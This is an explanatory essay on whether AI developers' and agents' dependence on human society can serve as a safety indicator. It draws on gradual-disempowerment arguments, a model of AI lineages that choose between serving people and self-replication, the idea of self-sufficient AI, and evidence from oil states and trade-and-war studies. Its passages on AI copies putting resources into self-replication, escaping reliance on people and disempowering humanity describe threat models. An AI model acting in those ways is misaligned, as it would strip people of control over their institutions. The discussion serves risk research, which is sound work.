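# Measuring how much AI developers and AI agents depend on human society, as a safety indicator

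## What would be measured, and why would it bear on safety?

AI developers are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They get nearly everything they use from other people: work from engineers and contractors, processors from chipmakers, electricity from power companies, money from investors and customers, and permission from governments to build data centres and sell what runs in them. Much of what they now sell is AI agents, which are systems that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser. Agents also depend on the rest of society, because they need a computer to run on, somebody to pay for it, and often a person to get them running again when the hardware or network fails.

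In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler supposed that machines would treat people kindly because machines could not exist without people. Lo and Zhao (2026) open *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* with his remark and work out when it would hold. If he was right, how much AI developers and AI agents still need from everyone else matters for safety. While they need a lot, they have a reason to keep people alive and willing to cooperate, and a steady fall in that need would mean the reason is weakening.

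### Ties and their direction

A dependency tie runs from a party that needs something to the party that supplies it. For example, a developer that buys processors from the chip company Nvidia has a tie to Nvidia, and a hospital that uses the developer's model to read scans has a tie to the developer.

AI developers' and agents' dependence on society is different from society's dependence on them. Only the first is the proposed safeguard, because it gives outsiders something they can withhold. The second may even work against outsiders, since a society that cannot run its hospitals without AI will hesitate to switch the AI off. People easily confuse the two, partly because one transaction often involves both. A hospital depends on the developer for the service, and the developer depends on the hospital for the fee. But if the developer has a million other customers, ending the arrangement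 would harm the hospital far more than the developer. Figures on how many people use AI are the easiest to find, but they mostly reflect users' dependence on AI.

### Density

The simplest way to measure ties is to count them. Density is the number of ties present divided by the number that could exist. For example, three imaginary developers and six outside groups have 3 × 6 = 18 possible ties, if we count only those that run from a developer to a group.

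| | Workers | Chipmakers | Power companies | Investors | Customers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Developer B | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Developer C | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

Developer A has nothing to sell yet and is funded by investors. Developer B belongs to a rich parent company that makes its own chips, and operates in the only one of the three countries that requires a licence. Developer C has its own generators. Twelve of the 18 possible ties exist, so the density is 0.67.

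Density can stay the same after a large change in dependence and fall after a trivial one. Suppose A hands most of its work to AI agents and cuts its staff from 1,000 people to 10. It still needs some workers, so the tie remains and the density is still 0.67. If B's government instead abolishes a licence it had never refused to anyone, one tie disappears and the density drops to 11/18, or 0.61.

Density counts every tie as one, so it doesn't reflect how large the tie is or how easily the developer could replace the supplier. If A can choose among ten power companies, it can replace one with some paperwork. But if only one firm in the world makes the processors A needs, losing that firm could stop its work for years.

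Density can also hide the direction of dependence. Counting the ties that run the other way, from the six groups to the developers, doubles the possible number to 36. If the developers start with 12 ties and the groups with 4, the density is 16 out of 36, or 0.44. If the developers then lose 8 ties over ten years while the groups gain 8, the density is still 0.44, even though most of the ties now run from the groups to the developers. A useful measure would count the two directions separately and weight each tie by its size and by how hard the supplier is to replace.

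### Why need might keep institutions serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for treating dependence on people as a safeguard. It looks beyond the AI industry to economies, states and cultures, and discusses why these serve people at all and whether they would continue to if AI did most of the work.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that such large systems are roughly in line with human interests, despite wars and pollution, and that pressure from people keeps them that way. People apply this pressure explicitly when they vote and choose what to buy, and implicitly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A state that needs taxes, soldiers and clerks has to keep its population reasonably healthy and educated, and the soldiers and clerks can delay carrying out orders that disgust them. For the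 United States, Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) and labour's share of GDP at about 60%. The first figure roughly indicates how much production follows what households want, and the second how much income people receive because their work is needed. The official series for consumer spending, FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product*, was 67.9% in 2024, which is close to the 70% figure.

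Both pressures weaken as the systems come to rely on AI instead of people. Most households buy with their wages. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and production shifts towards whoever has the money, which might be companies buying chips and electricity from one another. People who lose their jobs keep their votes, but an election binds a government partly because the government needs people who could refuse to cooperate, as taxpayers, officials, police officers and soldiers. A government that draws its revenue from AI companies and runs its offices on AI has less to fear from voters it ignores. The explicit pressure therefore depends partly on the implicit one.

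All of this could happen without anyone intending it or any AI system deceiving anyone. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its own *Gradual disempowerment*, describes how competition could cause it. In its scenario, a financial firm beats its rivals by adopting AI traders, a politician wins with the help of AI advisers, and their competitors copy them. Later, when a company's board tries to overrule its AI's strategy, the share price falls. Failure in one social system can then spread to another, because companies that no longer answer to ordinary people can still influence governments.

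Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over economies, states and cultures as AI replaces people in them. In the extreme case it ends in extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes another possible outcome, in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real say over where civilisation goes.

A good reply to the argument about buying is that some people will own the machines, and these shareholders will have money to spend whether or not anyone employs them. A government could spread that money further by taxing AI companies and paying everyone a dividend, which would keep production directed at human wants. But people's income would then depend on a law rather than on employers needing their work, and they would have to rely on others to keep that law in place. Whether one accepts the argument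 depends largely on how durable one thinks such laws would be once the recipients had little bargaining power.

80,000 Hours lists other doubts. Advanced AI might help societies manage the problem, and AI systems that are not scheming against people might never do damage on the scale of an existential catastrophe. The organisation says it is very uncertain how likely these scenarios are, which seems right because the argument relies mainly on historical analogy and reasoning about incentives.

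A harder objection is that being needed protects people who are able to refuse, but may do very little for those who aren't. Slave plantations could not operate without the people who worked on them, yet they did not serve those people's interests. A measure of need alone would give such a plantation a high score.

### Need without a reward for good conduct

Lo and Zhao reach a similar conclusion about AI systems using a mathematical model. They model lineages, which are families of AI systems that share the same underlying model and infrastructure. Each running copy in a lineage either uses some of its resources to provide a service to people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or uses all of them to make more copies of itself. The second kind multiplies faster in ordinary times, so one would expect it to take over.

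A shared failure can stop them, because copies that run on the same infrastructure can all go down together. The danger grows with the number of copies, and Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. After such a failure, people do much of the repair. If they first restore the copies that have served them, service works like insurance, since the lineage grows more slowly in good years but survives a bad one. Over many generations, natural selection then favours a lineage that mixes service with self-directed behaviour over one that is purely self-directed.

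The policy works only under two conditions. First, people must direct their help accurately at the copies that behave well. Below a certain accuracy, selection favours no aligned behaviour, even if the AI systems cannot repair themselves. Second, the systems must continue to need the help. Once their capacity for self-repair is high enough relative to what people can offer, aligned behaviour disappears even if people direct their help perfectly.

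Either condition can fail without anyone intending it to. As the number of AI systems grows, each copy has less to gain from a limited supply of human repair. People may also stop telling good systems from bad ones, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits from it whether or not they check.

A power company that sells electricity to any AI developer at the posted price therefore has a tie to every developer but gives none of them a reason to behave better. Even then, dependence can limit harm. In the model, AI systems that cannot repair themselves never drive the human population to zero, because as the population shrinks, the systems break down more often and do less harm. Avoiding extinction does not ensure that people are treated well, however. The result is also a theorem about simplified populations and is not based on data from real AI companies.

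### Decoupling, and what a warning would require

Decoupling is the process by which AI developers or AI agents come to need less and less from the rest of society. Its extreme is what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, systems and infrastructure that could keep running and multiplying with no people alive. Ordinary economic statistics might look excellent throughout this process. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a related condition, the "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity grows rapidly while humans lose control of it.

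A description of decoupling only has to be accurate about the present. An early-warning indicator must also change far enough ahead of an event for someone to act, without raising many false alarms. The forum post *I started with a workplace question* surveyed employees about their own habits to explore whether people's mental dependence on AI might be an early sign of disempowerment. The post acknowledges that its survey falls short of an early-warning indicator. It questioned employees only once, so it could not establish that anyone's abilities had declined.

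Repeated measurement is necessary, then, but it does not provide a warning by itself, as the labour share shows. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, reported a record low for the United States. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), the share had held between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century. The 52.8% figure should not be compared with the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues gave in January 2025, because the two are different measures. The series with the record low covers nonfarm business, and a chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, has it mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. Most of the decline therefore came before AI agents did much work. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in November 2026 that AI had so far displaced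 relatively few workers. The labour share may well fall further because of AI, but anyone watching it for signs of decoupling would have been on alert for about twenty years.

Consumer spending would have been an even more misleading measure of how much the government depended on people. It fell from 69.3% of US GDP in 1940 to 48.4% in 1944, when the government needed almost every worker and soldier it could find for the war.

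The opposite error is to miss the change altogether. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that this is likely because each loss of control may be too slight for anyone to notice the trend until people have already given up their authority. The paper suggests that methods like time-series forecasting might detect the trend sooner, once researchers have formally defined what they are looking for.

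The literature contains several proposals for metrics but no agreed index. Kulveit and colleagues call for measures of human and AI influence. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) advises organisations to track how many decision-makers are still human. A volunteer website, *Tracking AI Influence*, collects indicators of AI's place in the economy, culture and government. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies what happens to individual users of AI models. It distinguishes this from the structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which it treats as more lasting.

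These projects do not all measure the same quantity, and it is not always clear whether a given number is a bad sign. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of programmers. If they all let AI write their code, they may have lost control of their work or may simply be getting more done, and the adoption figure is the same in both cases.

This problem is acute for the measure closest to a dependency tie. In *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)*, Mairittha and Phorncharoenmusikul (2025) calculate the share of tasks that an AI system completes without mandatory human intervention. Systems that secretly relied on human workers scored 0.38, and systems that followed their design rules scored 0.85. They want developers to reach a high score before releasing a product, as proof that the AI really does the work. But people who regard dependence on humans as a safeguard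 would worry about a rising score.

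## Do governments answer less to people whose money and labour they need less?

Some governments already get most of their money from an industry, usually oil, that employs few of their people. They are the nearest thing to a test of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues that a state will serve its people less if it needs them less.

Political scientists call states that rely heavily on rents "rentier states". A rent is income from owning something scarce, beyond what it costs to produce. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) draws on Hazem Beblawi's definition of a rentier state, in which foreigners pay the rent, it goes directly to the state, and only a few people do the work that generates it. Oil has at times supplied more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Libya and several other states in the region.

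### How oil money might free a government

In early modern England and France, rulers who wanted more tax had to bargain with the people who would pay it, and many historians trace representative government to those bargains. A ruler with oil revenue can keep taxes low or do without them, and according to the theory, people who pay little tax have less reason to ask what the ruler does with the money.

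A government can also use oil money to buy support with jobs, subsidies and favours, which political scientists call patronage. Some scholars think Mexico's oil boom of the 1970s prolonged one-party rule in this way. Or the government can spend the money on repression. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a special presidential guard.

Only the argument about taxes is strictly about how much a government needs its people. Buying support and hiring police depend on how much money the government has, and it could do both with the same sum raised from taxpayers. This distinction affects what to measure, because oil's share of revenue indicates how far a government can do without taxpayers, while the size of its budget indicates how much support and force it can buy.

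### Comparing countries with one another

Ross tested the theory on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He examined whether a country's fuel exports, relative to GDP, predicted its democracy score (from 0 to 10) five years later, controlling for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the country's earlier score. In his results, relying on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in the mid-1990s lowered a state's score by 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops did not lower the score. That fits the theory, since farming employs many people and brings the state little money directly.

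In Ross's model, oil exports reduce democracy more in poor countries. A new oil field that exports $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income per head is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000.

Ross's evidence on the mechanisms was weaker. Governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales were more democratic, but allowing for this shrank oil's estimated effect by only 17%. Allowing for government spending shrank it by 7%, and for military spending by 6%, so Ross's measures left most of the effect unexplained. The political scientist John Waterbury had already questioned the argument about taxes, writing that heavy taxation in the Middle East had caused revolts but no pressure for democracy.

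### Comparing countries with their own past

Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in much besides oil, and its oil revenue may have little to do with why it remained an absolute monarchy. Comparing each country only with itself at other times removes the influence of anything permanent, such as geography or colonial history. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

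Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared resource income with democracy within countries over time, using data going back as far as 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, democracy tended to fall as resource income rose in eight and to rise in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. They also found no evidence that resource income makes countries less democratic in statistical models covering up to 163 countries.

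Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data, still compared each country with itself over time, and reached the opposite conclusion for recent decades. They dropped one assumption, that oil had affected politics in the same way for two centuries. Until the 1970s, a handful of large international companies kept most of the profit from oil in the developing world. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and by one estimate their share of the profit rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil makes a government answer less to its people only when the government gets the money, oil should have had little effect before the 1970s, and averaging over the whole period will hide the later effect.

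The raw figures fit this account. From 1940 to 1980, countries became democracies at a rate of about 1.7% a year whether or not they had oil. From 1981 to 2002, the rate was 3.7% for countries without much oil and 1.6% for oil producers. Among the producers with the most oil per person it was 0.7%.

These rates also explain why so few of the 53 graphs seemed to show a resource curse. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, so comparing them with their own past reveals no harm. Their progress looks slow only when compared with that of other countries, which were moving towards democracy much faster. Haber and Menaldo did compare oil states with their neighbours in some tests. When Andersen and Ross reran a version of these tests and let the effect of oil change in 1980, that effect shifted against democracy in all four tests, and the shift was statistically significant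 in three.

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of period. The reply is persuasive about the dates but weaker about the cause. Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they cannot prove nationalisation was responsible without better records of it, and something else may have kept oil states out of the democratic wave of the 1980s and 1990s. The effect is also modest, as they estimate that oil accounts for about 3% of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984.

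### Measuring revenue directly

Most of these tests measured how much oil a country produced or exported, although the theory is about what the government collects. *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2014) used a new dataset for 1990 to 2010 that separates taxes on oil and mining companies from all other taxes. In 29 countries, those other taxes made up less than 60% of government revenue. Only three of these countries counted as democracies on average, even by a generous definition: Botswana, Timor-Leste and Venezuela.

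Their statistical results vary with the method. A simple comparison of countries with their own past found that reliance on taxes had no significant effect on democracy, but that method is biased when the model also includes each country's earlier democracy score. Two other, more elaborate methods found that governments more reliant on taxes were more democratic. The estimated size of the effect is hard to believe, because one version implies that moving from no reliance on taxes to complete reliance would eventually add 144 points to a country's democracy score, on a scale with a maximum of 100.

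Prichard and colleagues then separated tax from non-tax revenue. More non-tax revenue generally went with less democracy, but more tax revenue did not reliably go with more democracy. So there is better evidence that non-tax revenue frees rulers than that taxes restrain them. The later journal version, *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2018), attributes the curse mainly to oil, because governments turn oil into revenue more easily than they do other minerals.

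Even so, oil seems to do more to keep autocracies in place than to bring democracies down. Andersen and Ross cite studies that found no average effect on countries that were already democratic. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) describes robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. There are regional exceptions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it. He argues that in very unequal countries, the rich fear democracy less when oil revenue reduces the pressure to tax them.

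### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the theory to AI that can replace human workers. They argue that governments and companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. A government that lives on taxes gains from schools, roads and fair courts because these make its taxpayers more productive. A software company offers high salaries and free meals because its engineers could leave. If AI did the work more cheaply, spending on people would no longer bring a return, and the money would go into AI instead.

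Drago and Laine argue that the state would have no financial reason to fund schools, even though most parents would rather have a human teacher. This is their answer to the common argument that some jobs will survive because customers want a human to do them. Drago and Laine also doubt that governments would make up for lost wages with a universal basic income, since a country that taxed its AI companies to pay for one could fall behind its rivals.

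Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, extends the argument to armies. He writes that throughout history the owners of capital have needed workers, and a country's military strength has depended on its population. Capable AI and robots could end both forms of dependence, which would give elites an incentive to undo reforms such as public education. Carvalho presents this as an extreme possibility, not a forecast.

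### How far AI resembles oil

An oil state still needs people to guard the pipelines and staff the ministries, and those people can refuse orders. Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to take over that work too. They add that AI, unlike oil, will not run out, so governments would not have the reason oil states have to develop other industries. If they are right, the record of oil states understates the danger. But no state has yet run without human soldiers and officials, so there is no data to estimate by how much.

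AI companies also have different customers from oil states. Oil states sell mostly to foreigners, so they can keep earning even if their own people are poor. Many AI companies sell to businesses that sell to households, so a government that let households become poor would damage its own tax base. Drago and Laine reply that companies could trade land, energy and computing power with one another and with wealthy individuals, leaving most consumers out. A country that exports AI services would also be more like an oil state than one that sells them mainly at home.

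AI income also differs from oil income in who receives it first. Since the 1970s, oil income has gone largely to governments. AI income goes to private companies, as most oil income did in the decades when Andersen and Ross found no clear resource curse. A government that relied on taxes from a few AI companies might have to bargain with them, much as early modern rulers bargained with their taxpayers. It could then become more answerable to the companies and less to everyone else.

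Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905 and had a capable, largely honest civil service. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, but by Drago and Laine's figures, oil supplies only about 30% of state revenue. Norway is therefore good evidence that a democracy can manage a windfall, but not evidence about whether democracy survives when people have no work to tax. Botswana is a closer case because it is one of the three democracies among the 29 countries that rely little on taxes, though it too still needed human officials and soldiers.

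Autocracies with similar oil income have also treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Carvalho similarly says that industrial countries built welfare states to stave off socialist revolution.

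People might keep some protection after their labour has lost its value if governments still fear revolt. Drago and Laine think this protection is unlikely to last. A ruler who makes concessions under threat can withdraw them later, and AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless. The disagreement is about whether people could still threaten a government that did not need them to run its police or army.

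### Revenue as an indicator

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country. Oil supplies about 75% of state revenue in Saudi Arabia, and mining about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Drago and Laine would see a shift from the OECD pattern towards that of resource states as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

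Most governments publish their revenue, so the share that comes from people's work is easier to measure than most forms of dependence. This share would include taxes on wages and on what people buy with them. However, international statistics often combine taxes on oil companies with taxes on all other businesses, so Prichard and colleagues needed data that separated them. Separating AI revenue would be harder, because businesses of all kinds will earn part of their profit by using AI.

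Wage taxes can also become a smaller share of government revenue without anyone losing a job, if they hold steady while revenue from AI companies grows. The oil evidence suggests that this would still matter, since money from elsewhere had the more consistent link with weak democracy. An indicator should therefore report the amount of AI revenue as well as its share.

It is unclear how much warning the measure would give. The 2018 paper by Prichard and colleagues describes the effect of revenue on democracy as long-term. Ross, by contrast, found that the link between taxes and democracy quickly faded when he used tax figures from two or three years earlier. Neither result gives a usable estimate of how long a government takes to change its behaviour after its revenue changes.

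Differences in institutions make the measure even harder to interpret. Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo get about the same share of state revenue from natural resources, yet Norway is among the world's richest democracies, while the DRC is among the five poorest countries and has a long history of authoritarian rule. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. The same fall in the share of revenue from taxpayers would thus be more alarming in a country with weak courts and a controlled press than in one like Norway. An index would need to record how strong those institutions were before the new revenue arrived, because a government that has already grown independent of its taxpayers may have weakened them.

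## Does trade between countries prevent war?

Oil states offer some evidence on what governments do when they need their own people less. Researchers have similarly studied whether two countries that need each other are less likely to fight. They have far more data for this question, because they can compare trade and conflict between thousands of pairs of countries over decades.

### Why trade might prevent war, or provoke it

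Montesquieu argued in 1748 that trade makes two nations depend on each other, because one wants to buy and the other wants to sell. War interrupts that trade, so the more they trade, the more both would lose in a war, and the more each should concede to avoid one.

Trade might also make war more likely. *Interstate Conflict and International Trade* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) surveys models in which trade leads countries to arm. In one, a small country gains more from trade, relative to its income, than a large one. It spends a larger share of the gain on weapons, and the large country can lose more in relative power than it earns from trading. Trade can also raise the value of what two countries are disputing. If both claim the same farmland and both export grain, access to world markets makes the land worth more and gives each a stronger reason to arm.

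A country that imports most of its oil may fear being cut off and go to war to secure its supply first. Trade gives countries more to lose from war but may also give them more reasons to start one, and we cannot tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

### How the studies work

Most studies treat a pair of countries in a single year as one observation, so France and Germany in 1975 and in 1976 count as two. Researchers record how much the two countries traded that year and whether they had a dispute, then estimate whether pairs that traded more had fewer disputes, after accounting for distance, alliances and other influences.

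Researchers usually take their data on disputes from the Correlates of War project, which grades each dispute on a five-point scale. The upper four grades are a threat of force, a display of force such as a mobilisation, a use of force such as a blockade, and war, which requires at least 1,000 military deaths. Wars are so rare that most researchers count the lesser clashes too. *Make Trade not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2007) uses 536,381 observations for 1950 to 2000. Only 2,390, or 0.45%, involved a display of force or worse, and 453 involved war.

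*The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace* (Russett, Oneal and Davis, 1998) measured how much each country in a pair depended on the other by dividing the trade between them (exports plus imports) by each country's GDP. It used the lower of the two results as the pair's score, because the country with less to lose is freer to start a fight. If trade between two countries equals 8% of one's GDP and 0.5% of the other's, the pair scores 0.5%.

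The data covered 1950 to 1985 and only pairs of countries that shared a border or included a major power. Pairs with a higher score had fewer disputes, but the evidence for this link was not very strong. If trade had no effect, chance alone would produce a link at least that strong about 9% of the time. There was better evidence that disputes were more likely when trade had shrunk relative to GDP over the previous three years. Chance alone would produce a link at least that strong only about 3% of the time.

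### Why researchers got opposite results

*Economic Interdependence* (Barbieri, 1996) studied pairs of countries from 1870 to 1938. Low to moderate trade went with fewer disputes, but very heavy trade went with more, whether or not the two countries depended on each other equally. The paper found no effect of trade on whether pairs went to war, but the data included only 14 wars, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

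Part of the disagreement may come from how each side measured trade. Barbieri used trade with the partner as a share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett used it as a share of GDP. Gartzke and Li (2003), in *Measure for Measure*, pointed out that a simple identity connects the two:

trade with partner / GDP = (trade with partner / total trade) × (total trade / GDP)

Two hypothetical countries each have a GDP of $100 billion. The first trades $4 billion in all, half of it with its neighbour. The second trades $80 billion, $8 billion of it with its neighbour. By Barbieri's measure, the first country is five times as dependent on its neighbour (50% against 10%). If dependence is instead measured as trade with the neighbour as a share of GDP, the second is four times as dependent (8% against 2%).

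Gartzke and Li found that countries with a high share on Barbieri's measure did tend to trade little overall. When they tested both measures, pairs of countries had more disputes when their trade with each other was a larger share of their total trade, and fewer when it was a larger share of their GDP. Barbieri and Peters (2003), in *Measure for Mis-measure*, replied that Gartzke and Li had used measures incompatible with Barbieri's and had drawn mistaken conclusions from the mathematics. Hegre (2005), in *Identifying How Trade Matters in Empirical Studies of Interstate Conflict*, thought the formula very useful but argued that some of the conclusions drawn from it hold only under very restrictive assumptions.

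*Measuring Interdependence and Its Pacific Benefits* (Oneal, 2003) rejected a partner's share of a country's total trade as a measure of interdependence. This seems right for the theory that trade prevents war by making it too costly, since a country that barely trades can lose half its trade without much harm. But the share does give some information about alternatives, because a country that sends half its exports to one buyer may struggle to find another.

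Results also depend on which pairs of countries are included. *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* (Russett and Oneal, 1999) found no relationship between trade and peace from 1950 to 1992 across all pairs of countries, but trade was associated with peace when the sample was limited to neighbours and pairs that included a major power. Restricting the sample this way is reasonable because most disputes occur within the narrower group. Thousands of other pairs, such as Paraguay and Mongolia, have almost no trade and no reason to fight, and including them can hide an effect among countries that might fight. The paper also found no sign that lopsided trade caused conflict.

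The difference in the periods studied probably explains less. Oneal and Russett's later study, *The Kantian peace* (2015), covered 1885 to 1992 and found that trade had reduced disputes for decades before the Cold War, including much of the time that Barbieri studied.

### Does trade cause peace, or peace cause trade?

Companies avoid investing in trade with a likely enemy, so peaceful pairs of countries would trade more even if trade did nothing for peace. Conflict also reduces trade, and Martin and colleagues estimated that after a military dispute, trade between the two sides falls more than 35% below its normal level and takes about 17 years to recover. *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade* (Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui, 2026) estimates that worsening relations over the past decade have put roughly $334 billion of trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China.

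A simple remedy is to use trade figures from a few years before each dispute. But hostility can last for decades, so the earlier figures may already reflect it. Another approach is to estimate both effects together, with one equation for how trade affects conflict and another for how conflict affects trade. Two studies that did this found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict.

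Hegre, Oneal and Russett reanalysed the data from both studies in *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010). One study had left distance out of its conflict equation, and the other had not properly allowed for the size of the countries. Neighbours trade more and also fight more, so a study that ignores distance will underestimate how much trade prevents conflict. With both problems corrected, the results again showed trade reducing conflict. Hegre and colleagues add that if violence damages trade, it would be irrational for leaders to ignore that loss. This argument assumes that leaders bear the loss themselves or care about those who do.

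When Martin and colleagues compared each pair of countries only with its own past, the benefit of trade between the two disappeared, much as the effect of oil did in Ross's study. They attributed this to unreliable trade figures for countries in conflict. This is plausible, but the cause remains uncertain.

### The evidence from air transport

A better test needs a change in trade that politics did not cause. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the change in trade that came from the growth of air transport to study conflict between 1962 and 2014.

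Better aircraft made it cheaper to move goods, but they helped some pairs of countries much more than others. Christopher Meissner, who co-wrote the study, and Philip Luck of the Washington think tank CSIS explain why in their CSIS article *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq travels 14,000 kilometres, through the Suez Canal and round to the Persian Gulf, while the direct air route is under 3,000 kilometres. Germany and Norway already had a short coastal route, so aircraft made little difference to them.

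Aviation should therefore have increased trade most between countries with long, roundabout sea routes, regardless of how well their governments got on. Feng and colleagues used this part of the growth in trade to test whether conflict fell more between countries whose trade had grown more because of aviation. They estimate that doubling trade between two countries reduces the probability of militarised conflict between them by roughly 30%. Conflicts that still occurred were less intense, and governments became less likely to regard each other as threatening rivals.

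They found the same pattern using a different event. In 1985 the Soviet Union opened its airspace, which suddenly shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia and increased trade between the countries affected.

A 30% reduction in a small risk is still small in absolute terms. In the data Martin and colleagues used, countries more than 1,000 kilometres apart had a dispute in about 0.3% of years. If the estimate applies to them, doubling trade between two such countries would prevent about one dispute every thousand years. Closer countries had a dispute in around 5% of years, but many neighbours trade by road or over short sea routes, so evidence from aviation is less informative about them.

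The method also assumes that aviation affected conflict only by increasing trade. Aircraft also carry tourists, students, migrants and diplomats, and if their visits make war less likely, the estimate will overstate the effect of trade. The method still provides the strongest evidence that trade itself reduces conflict, because its results do not depend on governments choosing to trade with their friends. *The Ties that Bind* (Wesseler, 2024) also used air and sea distances and found that larger gains from trade brought countries into closer political alignment.

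### Democracies and autocracies

Trade can restrain a government only if the government cares about losing it. *Trade and War, Revisited* (Ito, 2025) argues that elected leaders have to care, because citizens and firms that oppose a war with an important trading partner can help remove them from office. Authoritarian rulers have less reason to listen to such opposition.

One study examined 267,344 observations from 1976 to 2014, of which 1,178 were disputes. It found that pairs of democracies had fewer disputes when they traded more. The relationship was weaker for every other combination of governments, and the study found none between two autocracies.

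Ito finds that doubling trade lowers the probability of a dispute by about 0.05 percentage points, and he describes the overall effect as modest. But disputes make up only 0.44% of his observations, so the reduction is about a tenth of the average risk. That is about a third of the estimate from air transport.

Ito's result about autocracies is hard to reconcile with another finding by Feng and colleagues. According to the CSIS article, trade reduced the risk of conflict most in East and Southeast Asia, led by China, South Korea, Thailand, Myanmar and the Philippines. China was an autocracy throughout the period, and Myanmar was for nearly all of it. Trade may have grown so quickly in the region that even a weak effect added up. Or Ito's method may not have fully separated cause from effect, since he used the previous year's trade after failing to find a usable outside source of variation.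 It is too early to conclude that trade restrains only democracies.

### Why trade with everyone else might weaken restraint

Martin and colleagues noticed that world trade grew greatly in the 1990s without a clear fall in military conflict. They argue that trade with a particular country makes war with that country less likely, but trade with the rest of the world makes it more likely, because any one partner then matters less.

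Their model begins with a dispute, perhaps over a border. Each leader knows more than the other about how well their own side would cope with a war, and each has a reason to exaggerate in order to win concessions. If they exaggerate too much, talks fail, even though the two countries would be better off overall at peace. The probability that the dispute escalates is:

P = 1 − (L / V)²

Here L is the total loss that war would cause the two countries, and V measures how much each leader knows that the other does not. If L is half of V, the dispute has a 75% chance of escalating. If L rises to 80% of V, the chance drops to 36%.

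War adds to L by killing workers and lowering productivity, by making trade between the two sides more expensive, and possibly by disrupting their trade with others. The more a country trades with its enemy, the more it loses when that trade becomes more expensive, which discourages war. But a country that buys much of what it consumes from third countries loses less when war damages its own economy and its enemy's.

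Trade with third countries insures a country against losing trade with its enemy only if that trade largely survives the war. Martin and colleagues found no clear change in exports to third countries and a drop of around 5% at most in imports from them.

They then used their estimates to ask what the risk of a dispute in 2000 would have been if trade had returned to its 1970 level. These are the average annual risks for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart:

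| Trade levels | Risk of a dispute |
|---|---|
| Actual trade in 2000 | 3.31% |
| Trade with each other at its 1970 level | 4.63% |
| Trade with everyone else at its 1970 level | 1.93% |
| Both at their 1970 levels | 2.74% |

By these figures, thirty years of globalisation raised the risk of conflict between nearby countries by about a fifth, from 2.74% to 3.31%, and barely changed it for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart. The model also implies that globalisation makes a world war less likely, because if every country belongs to one of two blocs, there is no third party left to trade with.

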